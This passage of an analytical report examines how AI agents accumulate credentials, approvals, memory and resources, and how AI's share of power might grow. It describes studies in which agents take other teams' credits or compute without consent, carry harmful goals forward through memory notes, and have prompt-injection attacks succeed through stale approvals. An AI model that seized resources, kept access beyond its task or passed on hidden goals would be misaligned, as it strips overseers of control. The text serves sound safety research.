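Permissions often overlap. Extra credentials for the same database don't give agents access to anything new, but they make access harder to revoke, because an administrator has to find and cancel all of them. They also increase the number of agents that could misuse the access. If 100 agents each have a 0.1% chance of misusing it, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is about 9.5%. Copies of the same model may not behave independently, which would change that figure.

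Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure such overlaps in *AuthorityLens*. They examined three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode, under 13 combinations of settings. For each, they checked which of 599 outcomes were possible, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace or reading a credentials file. They then looked for the smallest groups of participants that could cause each outcome. A participant could be the user, an agent or an AI model that reviews the agent's requests.

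A participant scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it cannot contribute. Its score is the average across all 599 outcomes. In the Codex setting that asks the user for approval, the agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user's consent, and it cannot contribute to the other two. Its score is (318 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.764.

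Codex can also start more agents with the same permissions, which Chen and colleagues call replication. Each new agent scores 0.764, as does the original, because none of them takes anything from the others. Chen and colleagues treat the score as a measure of capacity rather than a share of a fixed amount. The scores of ten such agents sum to 7.64, but together they can bring about the same 597 outcomes as the original alone. In OpenCode, even a helper meant only for exploring code has the same score as the main agent.

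Authority can also become concentrated with almost no growth in what the system can do. When a user switches Codex to full access, the number of possible outcomes rises only from 597 to 599, but the share that the agent can bring about alone rises from 53% to 100%, because it no longer needs anyone's approval. The user's choice causes this change, and the agent need not have any inclination to gain power.

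Adding a reviewer has the opposite effect on the agent. In a Gemini CLI setting that almost never asks the user for confirmation, the agent scores 0.916. With an AI reviewer added, the agent's score falls to 0.468 and the reviewer scores 0.450. Chen and colleagues call this separation, since two participants must now agree. Separation restrains the agent, but it does not necessarily leave people with any authority. In a Codex setting where an AI reviewer replaces the user, the same 279 outcomes still require two participants, neither of them human.

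These scores describe possible outcomes and weight them equally. They also assume that each required reviewer is a real check. Chen and colleagues note that people approve most of the permission requests they receive, so the user's part in the 279 outcomes may be smaller than it looks.

### Claims on the same resource

When a resource is fixed, one holder's gain is another's loss. When GLM-5.1 took another team's cloud credits in the workplace test, the company's total did not change. If a person would otherwise have used those credits, control over them passed from people to AI, but if another agent would have used them, AI systems as a whole gained nothing.

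In *Worse Together*, agents shared a computing budget, and some took from others by stopping or shrinking their jobs without consent. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Claude Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 agents never did. The agents' combined budget stayed the same however often this happened.

The arrangement did affect what the agents achieved with the budget. With a group of agents, the value of the finished work reached 30% of the best possible result for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. With a single agent serving all the researchers, it reached 64% and 32%. Taking from others does not seem to explain this gap, since runs with unapproved interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Paliskara and colleagues suggest instead that groups did worse because no one was responsible for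 putting the most valuable jobs first. A group of agents can therefore hold a large budget and get relatively little from it.

Limits on capacity can also break the link between individual behaviour and the total. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had agents send jobs to two simulated servers. In the last round of one experiment, nine agents had a job left. One server could take six jobs and the other two. If m agents chose the first server and b the second, the number of finished jobs was

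C(m, b) = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

The researchers told the agents that the first server, which had recently recovered from a failure, had just completed a job. In all 24 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents then chose that server. They finished six jobs in each run, out of a possible eight, while the second server stood idle. Any one agent could have raised its chance of success from two in three to certainty by switching to the second server.

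Ezaki and colleagues then gave agents numbers with no instructions on how to use them. In some groups every agent received the same number, and in others each received a different one. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, different numbers spread the requests across the servers and increased the number of finished jobs, although the overall rate at which agents chose each server hardly changed. For resources with a cap, the total therefore depends both on how often the average agent makes a claim and on whether agents make their claims at the same time and place.

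### Measuring the aggregate

The easiest measure to collect is a count of agents, credentials or accounts. A count can measure how much surplus exists if it includes overlapping permissions only once, but it is poor evidence about power because it gives every item the same weight.

The proportion of spending or of important decisions that AI systems control would be a better guide to AI's share, but published statistics mostly measure other things. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) concludes that no single indicator captures AI's economic role, and presents several, including investment, adoption by companies, installed robots and the electricity use of data centres. Corporate investment in AI, for example, was $252.3 billion in 2024, but that is money people spent on AI, not money that AI systems decided how to spend. Measuring the spending that AI systems control would still require care, since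 an agent that pays an invoice its principal has approved controls very little.

AI's share of the economy may also differ from its share of power. *How to Count AIs* proposes a kind of company for AI agents and accepts that such companies could accumulate resources until AI controlled much of the economy. But it argues that people could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. A measure based on spending cannot show whether those powers would remain effective.

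A third approach is to measure the power people have left. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs of lost power in real conversations with AI assistants. In one pattern it found, assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that involved the user's values, and users seemed to follow the scripts word for word. The users lost some power in these cases, but the assistants may not have gained any lasting power.

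Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a measure for a whole population, developing an idea from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They intend it as a goal for AI systems, but it can also serve to describe a society. It begins with one person, h, and every goal g that the person might have. Let C be the probability that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it, reduced somewhat if it would take a long time. The person's power is

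I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, which makes a goal with a 50% chance of success count a quarter as much as a certain one. The unit is the bit. Someone who can be sure of attaining whichever of two goals they choose has one bit of power, and someone with 1,024 such goals to choose from has ten.

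The power of the whole population is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where this sum runs over people, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much inequality matters. A person with little power adds a large term to the sum and so pulls P down, while a very powerful person adds almost nothing. Take two people and set ξ to 1. If each has five bits, P is 4. If one has nine bits and the other has one, P is just under 1, although the number of bits is the same. Adding an all-powerful third person would not raise P at all, and Heitzig and Potham deliberately chose this property so that a few people's gains could not hide other people's losses.

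The paper also proves that other people's gains in power cannot always make up for one person losing their last bit of choice. Suppose everybody has one bit and one person loses it. If ξ is 3, no gain by seven other people, however large, can make up for the loss. In general, this holds for 2^ξ − 1 other people.

The choice of ξ also determines how small losses add up. In a population of a million people with ten bits each, everyone might lose a hundredth of a bit, roughly seven of their 1,024 options, or one person might lose all ten bits and the rest nothing. With ξ at 1, P falls by 0.01 in the first case and 0.0015 in the second, so the slight loss to everyone is worse. With ξ at 2, P falls by 0.02 and 1.03 respectively, so the complete loss to one person is about fifty times worse. Both values satisfy Heitzig and Potham's conditions. Deciding whether many slight losses of control amount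 to a serious one therefore requires a moral judgement about inequality as well as a measurement.

The measure has practical limits too. It requires a model of how the world works and of how people behave in pursuit of each goal, and Heitzig and Potham have so far analysed only small theoretical examples. It also leaves out the power of AI, so P can rise while people's share of all power falls. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an AI system whose research findings are partly too difficult for people to understand. People gain some power from the findings, but the AI system gains more.

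P is also based entirely on what individuals can do, given assumptions about how everyone else behaves, so it does not measure whether everyone could dismiss their AI agents at once. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could instead define a group's power by the goals its members can attain together. Measuring whether people could take back control would require a definition of that kind.

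## What lasts after a task ends

Surplus holdings can build up only if something survives from one task to the next. Suppose agents take an extra credential in every task, but their software cancels it ten minutes later, when the task ends. At the earlier example's 200 million tasks a day, about 1.4 million of these credentials would exist at any moment, and that number would be no higher a year later.

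Developers have usually built agents that reset in this way. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls them episodic, because each one finishes a task and starts the next from nothing, and contrasts them with always-on agents, whose behaviour depends on what earlier sessions left behind. A coding assistant that someone opens only twice a week counts as always-on if it remembers how the project works. Conversely, as *Artificial Id* (2026) points out, an agent can work for days on one task and then end without leaving anything to influence later work.

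### What can persist, and who can delete it

| What lasts | Where it is | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, and the dispositions they produce | The developer's servers, or any machine with a copy of an open model | The developer, by retraining or withdrawing the model, but nobody can recall every copy of an open one |
| Memory files and summaries | The user's machine or the agent provider's servers | The user or the provider, and often the agent itself |
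| Credentials | Wherever the agent saved a copy, with a matching record at the service that issued it | The issuing service or an administrator |
| Approvals | Often a settings file on the user's machine | The user, if they know the file exists |
| Accounts, money and running processes | Banks, cloud companies and other outside services | Whoever controls the account, or the company that hosts it |
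| Authority passed to sub-agents or successors | With each agent that received it | Whoever granted it, if records show where it went |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they largely determine how it tends to behave. Every session uses the same weights, so a slight inclination to keep access can reappear in millions of sessions that share no memory. But the weights don't store money or provide access to databases, so if nothing else survives a task, each new session starts without anything that earlier sessions gained.

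Deleting an agent doesn't necessarily delete what it obtained. If an administrator erases an agent and all its files, a credential it created still works at the service that issued it, and anyone with another copy can use it. Running processes can also be hard to track down. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares coding agents to operating systems, found that scheduled tasks survived between sessions and that the agents' own commands for listing and stopping running work were unreliable. One scheduled task survived but never ran when the agent worked without its interactive interface, so a task that persists may do nothing.

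Authority can grow as agents pass it on. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates the purchase to two other agents, allowing each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the principal ends up with two items. To prevent this, the system has to keep a shared record of how much of the original permission remains.

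Researchers have paid less attention to removing what lasts after a task ends than to creating it. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works related to always-on agents and found that the works focus more on accumulating and retrieving information than on controlling it or giving it up.

### Goals can end while holdings remain

The leftover database token outlasted the goal it served. The reverse can also happen if an agent records its goal in a memory file but loses all its credentials. Its successor then knows what to pursue but has to find the means again.

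Agents can leave things behind without aiming to. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 combinations of model and agent software twelve infrastructure jobs, such as recovering a failed database node. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, but only 38.9% of the checks on whether they had cleaned up. All the cleanup checks came from two of the twelve jobs, so that figure is weak evidence about agents in general. In one of these jobs, the agents almost always left an incident marked as open after they had fixed it. An open incident record gives nobody any power, and the agents seem to have left it that way because they stopped as soon as the system visibly worked.

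Ordinary software also holds more access than it needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had excessive permissions. Unused access would therefore have accumulated on a large scale even without AI agents.

Whether unused access counts as AI power depends on who could use it. A token in a deleted agent's files gives AI systems no new ability until one of them finds it, and in the Drift attack, human thieves found the tokens. But if a permission is in a settings file that every later agent loads, the next agent can use it immediately. It seems reasonable to count leftover access as AI power only if an AI system could use it without first getting new approval from someone. By that standard, a count of leftover tokens overstates the power of AI systems, perhaps greatly.

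### When a goal survives in memory

Goals can also outlast the session in which they arose. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) used prompts to give agents harmful goals that they could not yet act on, such as mining cryptocurrency on idle processors. The agents could write notes that later sessions would load. A new agent with an ordinary prompt then received an unrelated task in a setting where the harmful action was now possible.

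The first agent passed the goal on and the later agent carried it out in 58% of runs when the original prompt stated the goal outright, and in 18% when the prompt described only what the agent valued and how it behaved. This never happened in matched runs without the misaligned prompt. The researchers had searched for the most effective prompt for each model and scenario, so these rates show that a goal can persist but don't measure how often one would in ordinary use.

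The later agent had no harmful goal of its own and was only following a note in its memory. Such notes could also work when a different model inherited them. Das and colleagues ran up to 100 unrelated sessions after the first agent and before the later one. In five of eight tests where these sessions added many notes of their own, the original note remained almost fully effective. It lost its effect in the other three, which were the most harmful scenarios, in one case because a session in between added a warning that the note was malicious. The sessions could only add notes, so a goal might disappear sooner if agents could also delete them.

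### How an old approval comes to be reused

Coding agents often ask the user before they run a command that might do damage. To avoid asking again, many offer to remember the answer. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to these approvals in eight widely used coding agents.

Four of the agents, Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode, turn an approval into a rule that later tasks can use. Of the others, two rely on general settings, one keeps approvals only within a conversation, and one saves only refusals. A rule records only part of what the user saw. OpenCode saves the exact command, Codex the beginning of the command, Gemini CLI the name of the program, and Goose only the name of the tool. Someone who lets Goose run one script through its command-line tool has therefore also approved whatever else it runs through that tool. Codex's rules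 don't include the task or project the user gave approval for, and they apply in other projects too.

The researchers measured how quickly such permissions build up during ordinary programming work by counting how many actions that would have required approval at the start no longer did. In Goose, none required approval after one task. In Gemini CLI, the share that no longer required approval rose from 12% after one task to 44% after two and 84% after 64. In Codex and OpenCode, it was only 12% and 11% after 64 tasks.

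Zhang and colleagues then tested whether old approvals make attacks more successful. They used 508 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which material that an agent reads contains hidden instructions to do something harmful. Six models faced these attacks after up to 64 harmless tasks, under rules as broad as Goose's. The researchers chose the harmless tasks without checking whether the resulting approvals would help the attacker. An attack succeeds if the model attempts the harmful action, the software lets it through without asking, and the action then has the intended effect:

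P(success) = P(attempt) × P(no approval needed, given an attempt) × P(intended effect, given that the action runs)

The results for GPT-4.1 show which of these factors changed:

| Earlier tasks | Model attempts the harmful action | Attempts that need no fresh approval | Those that have the intended effect | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 0% | n/a | 0% |
| 1 | 39.3% | 17.3% | 78.0% | 5.3% |
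| 8 | 39.9% | 67.0% | 65.5% | 17.5% |
| 64 | 40.8% | 99.5% | 68.7% | 27.9% |

The model was hardly more likely to attempt something harmful after 64 tasks than at the start, but by then its software blocked almost none of its attempts. A roughly constant tendency had larger effects as permissions built up. After 64 tasks, attacks succeeded in 35.1% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 23.7% with Qwen3-14B and 11.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They almost never succeeded with Llama 3.3 70B or Claude Sonnet 5 because those models rarely attempted the harmful action, even with the same permissions.

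The starting rate was 0% partly because the experiment blocked every action that required fresh approval. Real users may be less strict. Parkinson and colleagues quote one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. If people approved harmful requests nearly as readily, asking them again would stop few attacks, and old approvals would account for less of the danger.

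In another test, the researchers ran Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose with their own approval systems on 55 cases. In each case, the approved action stayed the same, but something it depended on, such as a file's contents, had changed since the user approved it. Old approvals raised the success rate of attacks by 24.9 percentage points on average.

Narrower rules reduced the problem a great deal. This table gives the range for the four models that the attacks affected most, after 64 earlier tasks:

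| When an old approval still applies | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Whenever the agent uses the same tool operation | 11.4% to 35.1% |
| Only for the same general target, such as addresses at one email domain | 1.6% to 11.6% |
| Only for exactly the same target, such as one file or recipient | 1.2% to 3.9% |
| Never: a policy written for the current task decides | 0% to 0.9% |
| Never: only actions that the current task requires can go ahead | 0% |

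Even exact matching left some risk, because the same file or recipient can come up again in a task with a different purpose. Limiting approval to the current task removed that risk, but this result also follows from the design, since every attack required an action outside the current task. Under this limit, the user has to approve the same action again when it comes up in a later task.

These experiments show that access can pass from one task to the next without any agent trying to keep or find it. A later agent can use a leftover approval without new consent, so such leftovers count as AI power by the standard above. The results are not evidence that agents seek power, because attackers supplied the harmful goals.

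### How long agents' credentials stay valid

Researchers have mostly measured which kinds of credentials agents use, not how long they last. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,973 internet services that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. About 29% relied on fixed keys or tokens, which usually work until somebody cancels them. Another 30% used OAuth, which lets users log in and grant access, and can issue tokens that expire. The remaining 41% required no credentials, so agents had none to keep, but any agent could connect.

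Fixed keys were more common in a different sample. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. Many of these servers may have a single user, who can paste in a key.

A token that can expire may still last longer than its task. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) describes tokens that last from several hours to several days, and one protocol that recommends short lifetimes but does not enforce them. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) finds that A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, sets no strict expiry times even for sensitive operations.

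The longest measured lifetimes come from a study of websites rather than agents. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) tracked working credentials that websites had exposed by mistake. They stayed exposed for 12 months on average and 60 months at most, and the number of active ones fell by only 10% in the first month. A year is likely too high an estimate for agents' credentials, because these keys belonged to ordinary websites and people who publish their keys by accident are probably less careful than most. But the study shows how long a credential can last if its removal depends on someone noticing it.

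### Whether dispositions drift as memory builds up

An agent's behaviour can also change without any change to its weights, because the information it has stored influences its later actions. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and save summaries of useful strategies. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% when it had access to the summaries.

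The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It behaved safely until round 60, when its performance collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. In a separate test, the researchers gave leading 2025 models handwritten records of past successes. Several models chose, in more than 60% of cases, what had worked before over what served the user or the business. Without the records, no model did so.

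Most of this drift is in files that somebody can delete. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that unsafe behaviour dropped substantially when researchers removed the accumulated memory. Shao and colleagues tried a milder remedy, telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, but the coding agent's refusal rate recovered only to 66.9%.

Drift in the weights is harder to reverse. Shao and colleagues found that models became gradually less safe as they trained on tasks they had generated. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Deleting memory files would not undo this drift, although a developer who had kept the old weights could restore them.

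These experiments show that memory can reinforce whatever earned good feedback. An agent might learn to keep credentials in the same way if keeping one made the next task go more smoothly. But none of the experiments measured whether agents came to keep more access or gather more resources, and the customer-service agent gave its principal's money away. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a system that keeps memories according to how well they help with tasks tends to lose the ones that record safety limits. A reminder to return access after use could easily be among them, since returning access rarely helps with the next task.

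### Whether short sessions and expiring permissions break the chain

If permissions end with the task, an agent's inclination to keep them makes little difference. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, built a system that gives a coding agent extra access only for the part of a job that requires it. The system withdraws the access once an agreed event, such as the program passing its tests, shows that this part is over. It rejected all ten later attempts to reuse that access, while an otherwise identical system without withdrawal allowed all ten. Both completed the tasks equally well. However, someone has to specify in advance what each task may require and which event ends each permission.

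Expiry also works well against passive resistance, the most common kind in the SurvAIval experiments, because an agent can keep an expiring credential only by requesting a renewal, which somebody can refuse. Parkinson and colleagues propose also showing agents a running cost for access they hold but don't use. This would give agents a reason to return access early, and their permissions would still shrink to a small baseline at expiry if they didn't. How well this would work in practice is still unclear.

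Some effects of an agent's actions last after its permission to take them expires. An account it opened may still exist, and money it transferred does not come back. Parkinson and colleagues also note that an agent that loses the right to read information still has what it has already read.

Short sessions offer less protection than expiring permissions, because agents can leave information for later agents in many places. Das and colleagues compared several defences on the same 156 model-scenario pairs, using prompts that stated the harmful goal. With no defence, a later agent carried out the goal in 71% of runs. This fell to 34% when another AI model screened the agents' notes. When the researchers removed the memory tool, agents wrote the goal into ordinary files, and later agents still carried it out in 11% of runs.

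A reset can also erase the reason for a permission but leave the permission in force. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, argues that the system running the agent should reload the original assignment and recheck its permissions after every reset. Zava cites an OpenAI report of an agent that lost its context partway through a task and began preparing an unrelated malicious email, but never sent it.

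### Why companies want agents that last

Making agents forget makes them less useful. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent with a memory can avoid repeating work, adapt to a particular user and improve without retraining. According to *Artificial Id*, some work, such as defending a computer network while attackers keep changing their methods, cannot be cleanly divided into separate jobs. Lasting permissions spare users repeated requests and let agents run on a schedule, often when nobody is there to approve anything.

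Wen and Ku (2026), in *Knowledge Compounding*, argue that companies should treat spending on an agent's memory as an investment, because the stored knowledge remains useful and a newer model can inherit it. In their small experiment, a system that built a lasting knowledge base used about 47,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes, to answer four questions. A system that looked up relevant passages each time used less than a third as many, 13,600, while one that read all the material each time used 305,000. Four questions are too few to show whether the knowledge base would eventually use fewer tokens than looking up passages. Companies may adopt it anyway if they expect the stored knowledge to become more valuable.

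Much of this value comes from lasting memory, which doesn't require lasting access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours giving each agent a stable identity but only narrow, short-lived permissions, and lists the completion of a task among the events that should end them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that an agent should never pass on more authority than the principal meant to grant. Under such rules, a company could keep what its agent had learned and use it for years, even if the agent's access expired every day. These rules would be hardest to apply to agents that work unattended on tasks with no end, because a person or a program would have to renew their permissions regularly.

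## How holdings grow once agents have them

A leftover dollar differs from a leftover password in a way that the stock account has so far ignored. Somebody can invest the dollar and have more money next year, but the password stays one password. Growth in which existing holdings help to produce further ones is compounding. To include it, let the existing surplus grow by a fraction g each day:

S tomorrow = (1 − d + g) × S today + Nkpa

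As before, a fraction d of the stock disappears each day and new surplus of Nkpa arrives. If g is below d, the stock settles at Nkpa / (d − g). If g is above d, the stock grows exponentially, even if agents stop adding to it. The growth calculations below are original illustrations with invented figures, except where a source is cited.

Suppose the ten million agents leave behind $200,000 in unspent money each day instead of 200,000 credentials, and principals reclaim a thirtieth of the accumulated money each day.

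| Growth of the existing stock | What happens to the stock |
|---|---|
| None | Settles at $6 million |
| 5% a year | Settles at $6.02 million |
| 3% a day | Settles at $60 million |
| 4% a day | Reaches $309 million after a year and keeps growing |

An ordinary investment return makes almost no difference here, because principals take the money back before it can earn much. To grow faster than monthly removal shrinks it, the money would have to double about every three weeks. Holdings grow faster than they are removed only if their growth rate multiplied by the average time agents keep them is above one. Agents must therefore keep holdings that grow by 5% a year for more than 20 years on average, and holdings that grow by 20% a year for more than five.

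If principals never reclaim 1% of the daily surplus, and it earns 5% a year, that part reaches about $9.4 million after ten years, which is more than the rest of the agents' holdings combined. Only $2.1 million of this is interest. The remainder is surplus that nobody took back, so even in this case slow removal matters more than compounding.

### Which holdings can earn returns

Money is the clearest example of a holding that can grow, since an agent with a trading account can reinvest what it earns. An agent can also use computing time to do paid work or run more agents, but unused time is lost. Data and stored knowledge last longer. A system that predicts its customers' wishes well may attract more customers, who supply more data. Reputation grows in a similar way on any site that shows popular accounts to more people, but only while the audience stays.

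An unused permission does not generate more permissions, however long it remains valid. A token for an old database may give an agent access to other holdings, for example if the database contains passwords, but this is a one-time gain, not steady growth.

Even a holding that could earn a return compounds only if something puts it to use and the agent keeps the proceeds. Most of the surpluses researchers have documented, such as leftover tokens and old approvals, are not put to use, so they accumulate if nobody removes them but don't compound.

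### How a growth gap changes AI's share

Growth in AI's holdings doesn't by itself raise AI's share, because other holdings grow too. Let A be everything AI systems hold, and H everything that people and their ordinary software hold. If AI's share is s, then A/H equals s/(1 − s), which is the odds form of the share. Suppose that A grows at the rate g_A and H at the rate g_H, both after removals. The logarithm of the odds then rises by the difference between the two rates each year:

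ln[s/(1 − s)] after t years = ln[s/(1 − s)] today + (g_A − g_H) × t

The overall pace of growth doesn't affect AI's share of total holdings. If AI's holdings and people's holdings both grow by 30% a year, AI's share stays the same.

If agents' holdings grow 1 percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, the agents' share takes about 460 years to rise from 1% to 50%. Over that time, the ratio of their holdings to everyone else's rises from 1/99 to 1, so its logarithm rises by ln 99, or about 4.6, at a rate of 0.01 a year.

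| Gap in yearly growth | From 1% to 10% | From 1% to 50% | From 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 240 years | 460 years | 220 years |
| 5 percentage points | 48 years | 92 years | 44 years |
| 20 percentage points | 12 years | 23 years | 11 years |

The early part of such a rise would be hard to see. With a gap of 5 percentage points, AI's share goes from 1% to about 1.05% in the first year, and that increase is probably smaller than the error in any estimate of the share.

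*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models who ends up owning the income from AI. It uses a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, taken from earlier studies, for the returns that different households earn on their wealth. By that measure, AI systems that earned 5 points more than the average household would be good investors but not extraordinary ones.

Such advantages also fade. In Wossnig's model, a household with unusually high returns keeps about 92% of its advantage each year. If AI started with a 5-point advantage that faded at the same rate, the yearly gaps would add up to only about 0.63 on the logarithmic scale, and a 1% share would level off at about 1.9%. AI's advantage might last longer than a household's, since developers keep improving their models. But people can use the same models to invest their own money, which would narrow the gap.

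A slight tendency to keep things can by itself make agents' holdings grow faster than people's. Suppose agents manage all of people's investments, which earn 20% a year, and secretly keep one hundredth of the returns and reinvest it equally well. The total grows by 20% a year but people's part grows by 19.8%, so people's share shrinks by about 0.2% a year and falls to half in about 350 years. If the agents kept a tenth of the returns, this would take about 35 years. Both figures assume that no auditor finds the money in that time, which is much less plausible if the agents keep a tenth.

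The share rule covers only growth from what each side already has. When people hand an existing budget or business to an agent, A jumps without any compounding. AI's actual share could therefore rise far faster than in these figures, for reasons that have little to do with the agents' tendencies.

### Preferential attachment

Holdings might also grow because whoever has more attracts more. In this process, called preferential attachment, the more a holder already has, the more likely it is to receive each new unit. The statistician Udny Yule used the idea in the 1920s to explain why a few biological genera contain so many species. Herbert Simon applied it to word frequencies and city sizes in 1955. In 1999, Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert applied it to networks, in which new members tend to link to those that already have many links.

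AI systems wouldn't necessarily pull ahead in the same way. The simplest model of the process, a Pólya urn, shows why. The urn contains balls of different colours, and somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. A colour that makes up a tenth of the balls therefore has a one-in-ten chance of gaining the next one.

In a simple urn model, 100 holders each start with one ball of a different colour. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is returned with another of the same colour. After a very large number of draws, the top ten holders can expect to have about a third of all the balls, and the top one about 5%. The holders started equal, and the differences came from luck in the first few draws, whose effects lasted.

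Now suppose one of the 100 holders is an AI system and the rest are people. If the AI has a of the n balls, its chance of gaining the next one is a/n, so it can expect to have a + a/n balls out of n + 1, which is the same share as before, a/n. This is true of every draw, so the AI's expected share stays at 1% however large the urn becomes.

Luck can still move AI's actual share much, but only if AI starts with very few balls. If it starts with one ball out of 100, it has about a 0.6% chance of ending with more than 5% of the total. If it starts with 10,000 balls out of a million, its final share will typically be within a few hundredths of a percentage point of 1%. Millions of agents with small holdings are much more like the second case.

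AI's expected share rises if AI's balls have an advantage. Let each of them be 5% likelier to attract the next ball than each of people's. AI's holdings then grow in proportion to people's holdings raised to the power 1.05:

A/A₀ = (H/H₀)^1.05

Every time people's holdings double, the ratio of AI's holdings to people's rises by only 3.5%. When the total has grown a thousandfold, AI's share has risen from 1% to about 1.4%. The total would have to grow by a factor of about 10⁴⁰ for AI's share to reach 50%.

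This advantage is much smaller than the 5-point gap in the earlier table. If people's holdings grow by 3% a year, AI's holdings grow 5% faster, at 3.15%, a gap of 0.15 percentage points.

### When attachment is more or less than proportional

In the urn model, a holder with twice as much as another is twice as likely to gain the next unit. More generally, the chance can be proportional to a holder's total raised to a power β. The urn model is the case β = 1, and a higher β favours large holders more strongly.

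With β above 1, the largest holder eventually receives almost every new unit, so AI's share could end up close to 100% or close to zero, depending on whether that holder is an AI system. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (Wagner, 2025) reports a similar effect in models of wealth, where the starting distribution can determine later outcomes if the rich have extra advantages. Agents with a spare dollar each would start far behind large companies and governments, so this kind of growth would work against them unless one AI system already had a great deal or many agents pooled their holdings.

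The same is true if the advantage depends on each group's total holdings. With β at 1.1, a group that starts with 1% of all holdings falls to about 0.04% by the time those holdings have grown a thousandfold. People would be the larger group, so they would keep their lead.

When β is below 1, small holders catch up with large ones. In the long run all holdings tend towards the same size, so AI's share tends towards the proportion of holders that are AI agents. This is the only version in which numbers alone help: a hundred million agents among two hundred million holders would end up with half of everything. But it describes money poorly, because large investors rarely do worse than small ones.

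### What agent populations have shown

Holdings can become more concentrated among agents without shifting from people to agents. Suppose people have 900 units and ten agents have 10 each. If one agent ends up with all 100 of the agents' units, the agents are as unequal as they can be, but their combined share is still 10%.

Concentration also isn't evidence that the winners wanted more. Kohlrausch and Gonçalves (2026), in *Does a rising tide lift all boats?*, simulated 1,000 economic agents that followed fixed rules, without AI. When every agent's wealth grew at the same average rate but with large enough random fluctuations, the richest ended up with almost all of it. A rule that favoured the poorer party in each trade limited this only if it favoured them strongly.

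Populations of AI agents show concentration too. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) formed groups of 8 to 512 agents, all with the same model, instructions and tools. They recorded more than 1.5 million steps in which one agent revised, disputed, merged or delegated part of earlier work as the groups worked on linked tasks in areas such as coding and planning.

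Pieces of work that had already drawn attention tended to draw more. The effect was stronger in larger groups, though it levelled off for the most active pieces. Work therefore became concentrated in fewer agents. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of concentration, is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one holder has nearly everything. It rose from 0.20 in groups of 8 to 0.39 in groups of 512. In the same set of figures, the most active tenth of agents did 29% of the work in the largest groups, but elsewhere Venkatesh and Cui give a higher figure, equivalent to about 34%.

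Since the agents were identical, this supports the idea that early luck and attachment can create inequality on their own. But the "elites" in the title were agents that had done more of the reasoning in a task, and nothing in the study suggests that they kept anything afterwards. The concentration wasn't very useful either, since 68% of the runs with the most intense activity failed. When the researchers made agents merge their work more often, concentration fell and task success improved by 2% to 12%, depending on the task and how the agents were connected. Developers who want their agents to succeed may therefore have a reason to limit concentration.

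Lei and Lei (2026), in *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, measured something closer to wealth on AITRAP, a public platform where 22 agents, each using a different model, build on one another's reasoning and earn credits for it. The agents produced about 96,000 contributions in nine days in October 2026. The Gini coefficient of the platform's activity score was about 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.72. With only 22 agents, the interval is unsurprisingly wide, running from moderate to severe inequality.

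An agent's output was a poor guide to its score. One agent made 33,952 contributions and scored 20,141, while another made eight and scored 7,782. Lei and Lei point out that the platform taxed agents progressively for new contributions but hardly limited what they gained when others built on their earlier ones. A contribution that about 5,960 others had extended had a score close to that number, which is roughly the proportional rule of the urn.

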